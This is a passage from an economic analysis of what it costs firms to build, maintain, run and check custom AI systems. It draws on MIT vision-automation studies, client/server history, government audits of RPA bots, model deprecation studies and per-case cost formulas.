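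*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that as computing gets cheaper, vision automation will reach 23% of firms, which account for 60% of employment, by 2035. The paper treats training as the main fixed cost, and cheaper computing reduces that cost. The $3.5 million for engineers in the other study would not fall, so the projection may be too optimistic for firms that need custom systems. The paper also estimates that scale explains about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over people.

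Another reason people will probably still do part of the work is that computer vision automates only the visual part of a task, which is what Li and colleagues' study means by "full automation". A truck driver would still have to listen to the engine, and even airport screeners would keep about three-quarters of their present work. This kind of partial automation could last much longer, because better computer vision would not take over the non-visual work.

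### From images to language

Li and colleagues expect their framework to apply to language models, and Brookings argues that the two technologies are similar enough to have similar economic effects. The shape of the cost curve probably carries over, since language models also show diminishing returns to data, computing and size, but the percentages do not. Svanberg and colleagues point out that language models transfer more easily between contexts and that firms often already have plenty of text, so firms need less fine-tuning and can do it more cheaply. A firm may still have to pay for fine-tuning if the model needs specialised knowledge, such as details of the firm's products.

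For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), experienced workers judged language models' answers to thousands of text tasks. An answer counted as a success if it was at least minimally sufficient without edits. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Krass reports that success rates for different groups of occupations ranged from 47% to 73%. If progress continues at the same pace, the researchers expect a success rate of 88–97% by 2030.

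The developer of a general model spreads the cost of improving it over all its customers, so the 10.8% estimate for single firms is probably too low for text work that the model can do without fine-tuning. But a 70% success rate does not mean a firm saves 70% of the labour, because somebody has to find and redo the failed answers.

The entropy measure is also harder to apply to language. It works for choosing which of 50 accounts an invoice belongs to, because the possible answers are known in advance. The possible replies to a customer's complaint cannot be listed this way, so the formula cannot measure how much work a half-good draft saves.

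## What it costs to build a custom system

Before a custom system handles its first case, a firm pays people to specify it, collect data, write the software, connect it to other systems, test it and change how the staff work. The MIT studies combine most of these costs into one engineering figure, $1,765,000 in the 2024 version. Most of the costs depend on how complicated the work is rather than how many people do it.

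### The work, stage by stage

A firm that wants a custom system to read its suppliers' invoices first has to specify what the system should do. The clerks know how to treat a credit note or a bill for goods that never arrived, but often nobody has written this down. The cost of specifying depends on how many such exceptions there are and how many managers have to agree on them. Two clerks may follow as many rules as two hundred, although a large firm may have offices that do the same work differently. The OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI set up to build systems for clients, typically starts a project by studying where AI would be most valuable. The client's managers then help choose a few processes to work on (OpenAI, 2026).

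The firm also needs examples labeled with the right answers, and their price varies enormously. On the scale that Svanberg and colleagues used for computer vision, an image costs half a cent if it is very cheap to record, as with a camera above a conveyor belt, about $1.22 if it is neither cheap nor expensive, and $15.63 if it is very expensive. The same scale applies to recording the right answer. The researchers chose the formula behind these prices, so the amounts are rough.

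In the middle of the scale, an image and its label together cost $2.43. If the system had to choose between two equally common answers, the 640 images needed for 92% accuracy would cost about $1,600, and the 29,000 needed for 95% would cost about $70,000. If a doctor had to label each image, at the researchers' estimate of $17 for an X-ray, the 29,000 labels alone would cost about $490,000. These costs would be the same however many workers the system replaced.

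Engineers then build the system and connect it to the firm's other software. An invoice reader, for example, may have to find the matching purchase order, check for duplicates and enter the result in the accounts. The cost depends on the number and condition of those other systems. A firm with five clerks needs much the same connection as one with 500 if both use the same accounting package. TechTarget's *Is AI really cheaper than human workers?*, a trade-press article, reports that these connections often take significant engineering work. It adds that data preparation and failed experiments rarely appear in the original business case.

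The cost of security and legal review depends on how sensitive the data are and how much harm a mistake could do. Invoices contain bank details, and a system for a clinic would handle medical records. Reviewers have to examine the same data flows whether ten people or a thousand used to do the work.

Testing costs more where errors are rare but serious, because it takes many cases to find them. A firm may also run the old and new systems side by side until it trusts the new one. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, describe organisations that did this when they replaced large computers. For many months, some of them ran duplicate hardware and software that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

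Running the new system alongside the existing workers costs more when there are more workers, because the firm keeps paying all of them during the overlap. The full system must replace $631,000 of labour a year to be justified. For a firm just large enough to meet that threshold, three months of parallel running would delay about $158,000 of savings.

Training costs depend on how many people's jobs change, which can be far more than the number of jobs replaced. A day's training for the roughly 55 bakers needed to justify the bare-bones system would cost about $10,600 in wages, although the system replaces the labour of only 3.3 full-time workers. A firm that replaces three or four full-time inspectors might have hardly anyone to train.

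### Where the $1,765,000 went

The IBM demand-forecasting project behind the engineering figure took six months. Svanberg and colleagues reproduce its staffing from a 2021 case study by Thompson and co-authors:

| Role | People | Share of their time | Monthly rate per person | Cost over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM engineers | 6 | 100% | $40,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Client's engineers | 4 | 80% | $16,666 | $320,000 |
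| Subject-matter expert | 1 | 5% | $16,666 | $5,000 |
| Total | 11 | | | $1,765,000 |

IBM's engineers did 65% of the work and accounted for 82% of the cost. If the client's own engineers had worked all the hours at their lower rate, the project would have cost $925,000, so the higher rate for outside engineers accounted for nearly half of the total cost. A firm with enough suitable engineers of its own could avoid that extra cost, but small firms are the least likely to have them.

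The bare-bones version uses two engineers for 80% of their time, with the same small contribution from an expert, and no outside engineers. It costs $165,000, which is 9% of the cost of the full project. It takes about 18% of the hours, and each hour costs about half as much on average.

The expert's share looks very low. Five per cent of six months is only six or seven working days for the person who is supposed to know how the work is done. A system that takes over part of a clerk's job may need much more of the clerk's help to build than a forecast, which can go to a planner who otherwise works as before. The breakdown also leaves out lawyers, security specialists, managers and the time staff spend in training. Svanberg and colleagues call the figure the full cost of developing and deploying a production-ready system, but it is safer to treat it as the engineering cost.

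TechTarget reports that a beverage distributor considered using AI to cut the time needed to set up a new customer from two weeks to less than half a day. The project was expected to cost about as much as three years of labour for the team already doing the work, so the chief information officer decided to keep the team. The story comes from an executive at Rimini Street, which sells support for existing business software and so has an interest in customers keeping it.

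Five years of the team's labour has a present value of 4.55 times its yearly cost. If the quoted price of three years' labour covered only the build, the project could still have paid off over those five years, as long as upkeep, running costs and any remaining labour came to less than about a third of the team's current cost. We can't judge how likely that was from the reduction in time, since much of the two weeks may have been spent waiting for other people.

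### Co-invention

Bresnahan and Greenstein call the work that users do to make a technology valuable to them "co-invention." For a business computer system, this includes deciding what to use its output for and changing jobs and procedures to suit. They studied it at 12,545 large US computing sites that used mainframes in 1989. Many of these sites were considering a move to client/server computing, which divides the work between desktop computers and smaller shared machines called servers.

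By the end of 1994, only 15% of the sites had retired their last mainframe, though the trade press had expected a rapid change. About 60% had added server hardware, by the broader of the paper's two definitions. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because some sites left the survey early. The price of the machines was a small part of the decision, since hardware had historically taken only a fifth to a quarter of a typical computing centre's budget.

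The sites with the most complex systems were the slowest to move, although they had the most to gain. Sites that mainly used computers for scientific calculations moved early, while banks, insurers and state and local governments moved late. At those late-moving organisations, the computer system was part of daily procedures, so replacing it meant changing how people worked.

Software written in-house also caused delay. Among sites with complex applications, those with a share of in-house software about 25 percentage points higher took 10–15% longer to start. Among sites with simple applications, the difference was less than 3%.

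These delays are indirect evidence of cost, because the researchers had no figures for what each site spent on reorganising. A bank might also have waited because early client/server systems were less reliable than mainframes. But the researchers tested two other popular explanations, that sellers had locked customers in and that computing departments had obstructed the change, and neither fitted the pattern as well as the cost of reorganising did.

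Bresnahan told Stanford News that computers would take longer to put to good use than electric motors had, because white-collar work varies so much. He thought making aeroplanes had more in common with making bicycles than Walmart had with Stanford University. If he was right, a procedure worked out in one office may be of little use in another.

### Intangible investment and the J-curve

Much of the spending on co-invention is hard to see in a firm's accounts. If accounting staff spend part of a year redesigning their procedures for a new system, the firm records their wages as an ordinary expense, even though the new procedures will be useful for years. Economists call this kind of spending an intangible investment.

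Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, model how redesigning work distorts productivity statistics. While the staff are redesigning their work, the firm pays for labour that yields no measured output, so official figures understate productivity growth. Later the firm benefits from the new procedures, and the figures overstate growth because they omit the investment that produced those benefits. Plotted over time, the error goes down and then up, like a J.

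The researchers applied the model to the US economy. After they adjusted for intangible investment related to computer hardware and software, their estimate of total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

This estimate is for the whole economy, so a firm can't use it to decide what percentage to add to a $1,765,000 project, but it is a good reason to include staff time in the budget. It also suggests that the firm should not follow the MIT calculation in writing everything off after five years. Documented procedures and clean records may still be useful when the firm replaces the system.

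### Engineers inside client firms

In 2026, two leading AI companies set up businesses to do this work for customers. OpenAI announced its Deployment Company on May 11, with more than $4 billion in initial investment. OpenAI owns a majority of the business, which has 19 partners, made up of investment firms, consultancies and companies that integrate computer systems. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would bring the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

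OpenAI calls these staff "forward deployed engineers". They work inside the client's organisation, building and testing systems and connecting OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools, controls and procedures. Their work largely matches the stages described above.

A week before OpenAI's launch, Anthropic announced a similar venture with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes the intended customers as mid-sized companies, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build and run custom AI systems themselves. A project typically starts with a small team. In a network of physician practices, for example, engineers would work with clinicians and IT staff to build tools for documentation, medical coding and insurers' approvals. In a joint press release,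 Anthropic (2026) and its partners say the venture is a standalone firm with some of Anthropic's engineers on its team, and that its investors' network includes hundreds of companies. Chowdhry (2026), in *Anthropic Partners With Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, And Goldman*, puts the venture at $1.5 billion, but Anthropic's announcement gives no sum.

Neither company's announcement includes prices or the number of engineers a client would get. WinBuzzer (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed a pricing model at launch. Without this information, outsiders cannot calculate the scale at which a client would break even.

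If every project needed six outside engineers for six months, as the IBM project did, Tomoro's 150 staff could complete about 50 a year. OpenAI's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. Even with three times the staff, completing one project for each business would take more than 13 years. To reach most of them soon, the company would have to hire far more people or make each project much smaller.

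### Whether later clients will pay less

The new ventures are evidence that integration is still expensive. Both companies sell some of the most capable general models available, and they would have little reason to employ hundreds of engineers if customers could easily deploy the models themselves. Anthropic says that using its model Claude in a firm's core operations takes hands-on engineering and deep familiarity with how the business runs.

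But much of the expense could be a first-time cost. OpenAI expects to "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and bring them to more organisations. If that works, later clients can pay much less to use the methods and software that early clients are helping to develop.

The saving from sharing a system depends on how much of the work has to be redone for each client. Suppose half of the $1,765,000 project were reusable and 20 clients split the cost of that half. Each would pay about $927,000, and adding more clients could not bring this below $882,500, the cost of the half that isn't reusable. If upkeep stayed the same, each client would need to replace about $447,000 of labour a year to break even, down from $631,000. Sharing alone would bring the build down to the bare-bones price only if more than 90% of the work were reusable. AI-written code may also reduce the cost of the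 work that has to be redone.

The move to client/server computing offers some support for both views. IBM and other large sellers rewrote their main programs for the new machines, so their customers didn't each have to pay for the work. Small suppliers often found that their niche markets didn't justify a rewrite, and sites that relied on independent suppliers' software for a single type of mainframe were slower to retire their last mainframe. Sites with a lot of their own software started late but finished no later than others, which suggests that their staff had learned how to do the conversion.

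It is less clear that the lessons passed between organisations. Bresnahan and Greenstein argue that they often did not, because the first sites to switch had the simplest needs and their experience was of limited use to a bank. The paper's statistical model suggests that switching became easier over time, but its raw counts suggest that it became harder. Among the switches the paper classified as easy or hard, the share that were hard, meaning that a site added servers a year before cutting mainframe capacity, rose from 24% in 1988–90 to 50% in 1992–94.

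Investment firms that own many similar businesses may be better at passing on what they learn. If one medical group has built a tool for handling insurers' approvals, a second group under the same owner could adopt both the tool and the procedures around it. The price of a build could also fall even if it took just as many hours. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, describes Anthropic's venture as a direct competitor of the largest consulting firms, and competition might reduce the high rates for outside engineers. An AI company might also charge little for engineering to sell more use of its models.

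Firms can most plausibly share development costs for work that many of them do in nearly the same way, such as reading invoices or filling in insurers' forms. A system that is mostly reusable is closer to a shared service than a custom system. A firm with unusual procedures will probably still have to pay for most of the adaptation itself, however many clients its supplier has served.

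## What it costs to maintain, retrain and staff a custom system

A firm that pays for its own system also pays for every later change to it. In the bakery example, upkeep was a bigger obstacle than the price of building the system. The engineers who maintain a system deal with four kinds of problems, some much easier to notice than others.

### Why a working system needs work

A fault in a custom invoice reader might make it treat a credit note as a bill, so that the firm pays a supplier who owes it money. A programmer then has to find the cause, fix it and check that the fix hasn't broken something else.

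The invoice reader can also stop working because a connected system has changed. If an update to the accounting package renames a field, for example, the totals can stop reaching the accounts. The owner has to pay for the repair even though the invoice reader hasn't changed.

Rules and procedures change too. The government may raise a tax rate, or the finance director may decide that managers must approve bills over $2,000 instead of $5,000. Clerks can learn the new limit from an email, but if the old limit is in the system's code, someone has to edit the code, test it and install the new version.

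The fourth cause is data drift. If the firm starts buying from suppliers abroad, the model will receive documents with layouts that weren't in its training data and misread more of them, as the classifier for Spanish electricity bills did. Drift is hard to notice because the program still runs and its answers look normal.

A firm that handles 200 invoices a month faces the same accounting update and tax change as one that handles 20,000. The larger firm will still have somewhat more upkeep, because heavy use exposes rare faults sooner and more suppliers bring more new invoice layouts.

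### Maintenance as a share of software costs

*Characteristics of application software maintenance* (Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins, 1978) gives rough estimates that maintenance takes up to 75–80% of the money and effort organisations put into software. That figure is often repeated, but it did not come from the paper's own survey, which got 69 replies from 120 organisations and confirmed only that maintenance and enhancement took up much of programmers' time.

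"Maintenance" was also a broad term. Of the effort it covered, 17.4% went on correcting faults, 18.2% on adapting software to changes around it, 60.3% on improving it and 4.1% on other work. Owners could have postponed many of the improvements. Even if maintenance did take 75–80% of the total, correcting and adapting would account for only a little over a quarter of it. (Quotations of this split vary, and DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance* lists several versions that contradict each other.)

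The managers who answered the survey may have underestimated repairs. *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories* (Schach, 2003) compared the survey with records of changes to a commercial product and two large open-source programs. Corrections made up over half of all maintenance, more than three times the share the managers had reported. None of the three was an office system, so an invoice reader might have a different mix of maintenance work.

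According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), 24 federal agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79% of their IT spending, on operating and maintaining existing technology in the 2025 fiscal year. That share includes the cost of running systems as well as repairing them. It also covers one year's spending on systems of all ages, so it doesn't show how much of a single system's lifetime cost goes to maintenance. An agency that built nothing new would have a share of 100%, even if its old systems cost little to run.

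For a firm planning a system, the yearly cost of upkeep is more useful than its share of the total cost. In the 2024 MIT study, upkeep makes up 77% of the five-year cost of the bare-bones system and 38% of the cost of the full one, but the bare-bones system costs about half as much to maintain. Its upkeep share is higher only because it is so much cheaper to build.

The MIT studies also assume that the cost of upkeep by engineers stays the same every year, but GAO reports that the cost of old systems rises over time. Eight of the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement use outdated programming languages, and agencies may have to pay extra for the few people who still know them. Those systems are 23 to 60 years old, so the risk is small for a firm that replaces its system after five years but becomes serious if the firm keeps putting it off.

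### What machine learning adds

Programmers call the work that a shortcut leaves for later "technical debt", after a comparison the programmer Ward Cunningham made in 1992. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, the Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to models that learn from data. They argued that such systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software plus others of their own.

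One of these is entanglement. A trained model combines all its inputs, so changing one can alter how much the others count, whereas in well-organised software a programmer can often change one part without affecting the rest. The engineers describe a company that moves to new product numbers but keeps the old ones in the model's data too. A year later somebody deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, and the model, which still relied on them for some products, starts making mistakes.

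Another problem is that people use a model's output without telling the team that maintains it. A purchasing department might rank suppliers by how often the invoice reader flags their bills. The next change to the reader, even an improvement, could then spoil the ranking.

Models can also influence the data that developers use to retrain them. If clerks check only the invoices that an invoice-reading model flags as doubtful, the firm collects corrections for those but not for the ones the model misread with high confidence. Retraining on those corrections would leave the worst errors in place.

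Sculley and colleagues suggest that at least 95% of the code in a mature machine-learning system built around a ready-made package might be "glue code" that moves data into and out of the package. A company that switched to a better model would still have to maintain most of that code.

The paper gives no cost figures, and it reflects experience at Google, which has far more models than most companies. A firm with a single invoice-reading system won't have dozens of models that depend on each other, but it will have glue code and is less likely than Google to employ someone to monitor the data.

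### How models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when nobody retrains a model. Their 32 sets of dated records covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 shares, patients' waiting times at four clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They tried four standard types of model on each set, from linear regression to a neural network, making 128 combinations.

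The researchers ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each, they trained a model on a year of data up to a random date, then tested it on data from a random later time. They divided the later error by the error at the time of training, so a result of 2 meant the error had doubled. They included only models that were accurate at the start and only data without sudden jumps.

Models got worse with age in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year before it began to fail, but a linear regression stayed accurate throughout. A firm therefore can't tell from the data alone how often a model will need retraining.

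The 91% is the share of combinations that got worse. The paper sets no minimum loss for counting a combination as worse, and it doesn't give the average loss. The airports and shares supplied 26 of the 32 sets, so these were not 32 independent tests. All the models predicted numbers, such as a delay or a price, and models that read documents may get worse faster or more slowly.

Retraining is the obvious remedy, but Vela and colleagues point out that it requires a way to tell when the model needs retraining, a reliable method and a supply of recent correct answers. Those answers can be hard to get in an office. Clerks produced them every day when they processed the firm's invoices, but once that work is automated, the firm has to pay someone to label new examples.

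The cost of retraining depends heavily on the accuracy required. The MIT studies assume that each retraining needs a full new set of labelled images. At a mid-range price for those images, retraining six times a year would cost about $9,300 for a model with 92% accuracy and about $420,000 for one with 95%, which is more than three times the engineering upkeep of the bare-bones system. Retraining frequency made little difference to the national estimate in the 2024 study, but it could determine whether a custom system saves money for a firm that needs high accuracy and has to buy its labels.

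An AI system can also become less reliable while its model stays the same. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) examines this in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps and keep a memory of earlier sessions. Errors can build up as an agent compresses and revises that memory, though its replies may still look well-formed.

### When a supplier withdraws a model

A firm that builds on a supplier's general model may never have to retrain it, but it has to switch models when the supplier retires the one it uses. In *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. The version of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, about 16 months later. At that pace, a system with a five-year life would change models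 three times.

Fine-tuned models also stop working when the supplier withdraws the model they are built on. OpenAI scheduled several for removal on October 23, 2026. From January 6, 2027, its remaining self-serve customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs, so they will eventually have to rebuild their systems another way.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) used public code on GitHub to study how programmers respond when an AI model is shut down. It matched 3,933 code changes to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that had already shut down. An estimated 82% of the genuine moves to a new model came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it. In a hand-checked sample of the late changes, 40% were repairs to something in use and 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, so the 82% figure is not the share of working systems that broke.

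Longer notice seems to help. Only 14% of changes came late for an OpenAI service with a year's notice, compared with 79–98% for Anthropic models with two to four months. But notice is only part of the explanation, since 97% of changes came late for an OpenAI preview model with six months' notice.

Applications that only sent instructions to a model needed a median of six added lines of code, while fine-tuned ones needed a median of 693, though there were only 62 of those. Some failures were hard to see. One program for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time instead of showing the error.

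Six lines of code may take a few minutes to write, but the firm also needs to know whether the new model does the work as well as the old one. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to three successive versions of GPT, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose in all three subjects, but the model got reliably worse at 5–8% of the questions, meaning that its success rate on each of them fell by at least 20 percentage points.

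After the move to GPT-5.6 Sol, scores for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but barely fell when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in format. A clerk wouldn't mind a total with an extra symbol in front, but an accounting program might reject it. They chose difficult tests that left the models room to change, so the share of lost answers is probably smaller for easy office work.

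Other studies also support testing. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that when models judge search results, a major new version could do much worse with the same instructions, while minor updates were sometimes more stable. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the developers of an application called Tursio built a lasting set of tests after moving it through several versions of GPT. In Kim's sample, fewer than 5% of the programmers' notes mentioned such tests.

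### Software that clicks on screens

Robotic process automation (RPA) uses programs called "bots" to work through existing screens, clicking buttons and copying text as a clerk would. Bots are cheap to build because nobody has to change the underlying systems. For example, a bot can copy figures from an old records system into a spreadsheet without a new connection between the two. *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026), from the office that audits the US General Services Administration (GSA), the GSA Office of Inspector General, notes that bots are usually quicker and cheaper to deploy than traditional software.

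The same shortcut makes them fragile. *UFO2* (2025), a paper on a newer form of desktop automation, explains that RPA tools rely on surface details such as window titles and areas of the screen. A bot can break without warning when a button moves or a menu is renamed, changes that a clerk could work around.

Scripts that test software by operating its screens have the same weakness. In *Visual GUI testing in practice* (2020), 17–20% of the scripts for one program needed repair after a new version. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 48–59% of the scripts for a different program needed repair, but that program had changed more between versions. Two programs are too few to predict how often bots will break, but they suggest that an ordinary update can disable a large share of them at once.

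US government audits provide the best independent evidence on how organisations maintain bots. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) reported that it had 14 bots in use, saving 13,644 hours of work a year. *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), an audit by HUD's Office of Inspector General, found that only seven were in use and that they saved about 1,015 hours, roughly half of one full-time job. HUD had paid a contractor at least $489,885 for a bot that emailed reminders about overdue security training, which would save an estimated 100 hours a year. The auditors thought HUD's ordinary spreadsheet and email programs could have sent the reminders.

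HUD had also done little to plan for upkeep. The two employees who managed the bots had other duties and limited training. The responsible office didn't know that departments had stopped using two bots, or that a third was running in an environment meant only for testing. When HUD let its contract lapse in March 2022, nobody there had the capacity to fix a bot that stopped working.

Bots also need login details and access rights, which somebody has to review. At least two people at HUD could still use the system long after they had any reason to. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) addresses the same concern.

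A bot at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks whether companies are eligible for government contracts. *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), a report by the Treasury's tax auditors (TIGTA), estimates that the bot saved 2,740 hours in its first year, worth $328,800. The contractor charged $376,450, so the bot would appear to pay for itself in about 14 months.

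But that sum leaves out the bot's share of the wider automation programme's costs, which the IRS hadn't worked out. In the 2019 fiscal year, the programme's government staff, hardware, licences and services cost about $653,000, or nearly the whole yearly saving from two such bots. The programme spent another $1.5 million on a mixture of support, development and operations.

GSA claimed much larger savings of more than 240,000 hours a year from over 70 bots. Its auditors found in 2023 that it had no evidence for its claimed savings, but by June 2026 they were satisfied that it had taken the right steps to track costs and results.

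The HUD, IRS and 2023 GSA audits show that even a cheap bot needs a platform, monitoring and trained staff, and that organisations often leave these out of the bot's price. The audits don't record how often screen changes broke bots, so they can't confirm that these breakages were the main expense. HUD wasted much of its money by choosing poor projects.

### The smallest workable support team

Even one small system needs someone who understands the code. That person must also know the work the system does, or find a colleague who does. *Problems in application software maintenance* surveyed 487 organisations and found that users' knowledge explained about 60% of the shared variation in maintenance problems, more than programmers' effectiveness and software quality combined. If the clerks who knew the exceptions have left, an engineer may not be able to tell whether an odd result is a fault.

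The firm also needs cover for its engineer, who will take holidays and may resign, and another way to get the work done when the system fails. If a system that replaced three full-time clerks is down for two weeks, it leaves 240 hours of work, or about $11,000 at the average US labour cost. Finding people who still remember the procedure may be harder than paying them, so the firm might have to keep written instructions up to date or have someone process a few cases by hand each month.

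A team that maintains several systems can spread much of this cost across them. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year, about the rate for the client's own engineers in the IBM project. Suppose also that two engineers together spend half a full-time job on security, updates and being available, however many systems they maintain, and that each system takes another 5% of an engineer's time for its own faults and changes. These shares of time are invented, but the total for one system, $110,000 a year, is close to the MIT figure of $122,840.

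| Systems the team looks after | Engineers' time, in full-time jobs | Yearly upkeep per system | Salaries of $48,000 needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | $110,000 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.60 | $60,000 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.75 | $30,000 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.00 | $20,000 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1.50 | $15,000 | 0.3 |

A firm with one system has to replace more than two workers before it saves anything towards the cost of the build, while a firm with ten has to replace less than half a worker per system. Most of that reduction comes from the first few systems added, and the cost per system can't fall below the $10,000 that each one needs for itself. HUD's seven working bots saved an average of 145 hours each, worth about $6,800 at the average US labour cost. On these assumptions, such bots wouldn't have been worthwhile even with a very large team, unless the hours saved belonged to highly paid staff.

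Several systems can share maintenance staff only if they have enough in common. An engineer can apply the same knowledge to ten bots on one platform, but ten systems in different programming languages from different suppliers may need several specialists. Large organisations can set common standards and have enough work to keep a team busy. A small firm with one system can get some of the same benefit from a contractor who supports many clients, as long as it can find a replacement if the contract ends.

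## What it costs to run an AI system and check its work

Upkeep costs about the same whether a system handles a few cases or thousands, but each case also adds the cost of computing and often of somebody's time to check the result. If those added costs are more than a person would cost to do the same case, each extra case increases the loss, and the system loses money however large the firm is.

### The cost of an accepted case

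The price of one attempt understates the cost of a finished case, because some attempts fail and some errors get through. A fuller formula is:

Cost per accepted case = (computing per attempt + checking per attempt) / share of attempts accepted + expected cost of errors that pass

The last term is the chance that an accepted case contains an error, multiplied by the average damage. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a paper on spreading AI computing across many machines, uses a similar denominator. It divides total cost by the number of requests completed correctly and on time, so a provider with low prices can still be expensive if its machines often fail.

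The figures in these two examples are invented, except for the labour cost of $47 an hour, which is roughly the US average. In the first, a paralegal needs an hour to list a client's obligations under a contract. Checking an AI-written list takes 45 minutes, because the only way to find a clause the AI missed is to read the contract. In the second, a clerk needs four minutes to enter an invoice. The accounting program tests whether the AI's figures add up and match the purchase order, and a clerk looks at one invoice in ten, so checking takes the clerk an average of 15 seconds per invoice.

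| | Contract | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per attempt | $0.50 | $0.02 |
| Checking per attempt | $35.25 | $0.20 |
| Share of attempts accepted | 70% | 90% |
| Computing and checking per accepted case | $51.07 | $0.24 |
| Expected cost of errors that pass | $5.00 | $0.40 |
| Total with AI | $56.07 | $0.64 |
| Total for a person, including errors | $52.00 | $3.33 |

Computing makes up only 71 cents of the $56 cost of an AI-written list for a contract. Even if computing were free, the list would still cost over $3 more than the paralegal's.

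The AI saves $2.69 on each invoice, even though it makes twice as many costly errors as the clerk. That saving has to pay for building and maintaining the system. If it cost as much as the bare-bones system in the MIT study, about $159,000 a year over five years, the firm would need about 59,000 invoices a year to break even. One more minute of checking per invoice would raise that to about 87,000.

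### What happens to rejected work

The formula treats a rejected attempt as worthless, which sometimes overstates the cost. Someone who has just read the whole contract could add the missing clause to the list. If that took 15 minutes for each of the 30% of lists that fail, the cost with AI would drop to about $44, and the firm would save money. The formula can also understate the cost, because it assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that failed on a difficult case will often fail on it again.

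*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on 1,320 professional tasks, used a more realistic rule. An expert asks a model to do the task, reviews the result, tries again if necessary, and does the work personally if no attempt is good enough. With a single attempt, the expected cost is the cost of computing and review, plus the cost of the expert doing the whole task multiplied by the share of attempts that fail. The attempt saves money on average if computing and review cost less than the expert doing the whole task multiplied by the share of attempts accepted.

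The tasks took experts seven hours on average, and reviewing a result took 109 minutes and cost $86. At the same hourly rate, seven hours of work cost about $330. Graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as a human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. If experts accepted exactly that share and did the remaining tasks themselves, trying the model once on each task would reduce the average cost to about $260, a saving of only about a fifth, ignoring computing costs.

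Newer models would do better. At 90% acceptance, the cost would be about $119, and review would make up almost three-quarters of it. Better models reduce how much work experts have to redo, but they don't necessarily make a seven-hour piece of work quicker to read. These were professional tasks with complete instructions, so the figures would be different for an invoice clerk's work.

### Why checking gets cheaper more slowly than computing

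Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this difference. In their model, computing and accumulated knowledge keep making tasks cheaper to automate, but the cost of checking the results depends on human time, which doesn't get cheaper in the same way. They point out that the first popular AI products made chat replies, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds.

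TechTarget reports that AI generates nearly 70% of the production code at Litera, a legal technology company, but an engineer still has to review and approve every line. Litera's chief technology officer regards a missed clause as a professional liability event, so errors are expensive and the company has good reason to pay for the review.

Catalini and his co-authors also warn that firms will be tempted to skip the check because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the damage. Using one AI to check another can give false confidence if both miss the same kinds of error. *GDPval* reports a more encouraging result for its automated grader, which agreed with human experts on which of two pieces of work was better 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between the experts themselves. But choosing the better of two documents is a different task from finding the one wrong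 number in a document that looks fine.

The theory fits routine work less well than professional work. An invoice can be checked against its purchase order, and a payroll run against last month's totals. Ordinary software can do this for almost nothing, so human time doesn't limit how much a firm can check. Once the firm knows the error rate, it can also check just a random sample, though it then needs a way to notice when the rate changes.

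### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

The price per token for the same level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. But a firm's bill is the number of cases times the tokens per case times the price per token. AI agents use so many tokens that the bill can rise while the price falls.

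An agent works in rounds. In each round it takes a step, such as opening a file or running a program, and the model rereads the whole history before choosing the next step. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens in the first round and 100,000 in the fiftieth, for a total of about 2.6 million. Over 100 rounds it reads about 10 million, so doubling the number of rounds nearly quadruples the tokens it reads.

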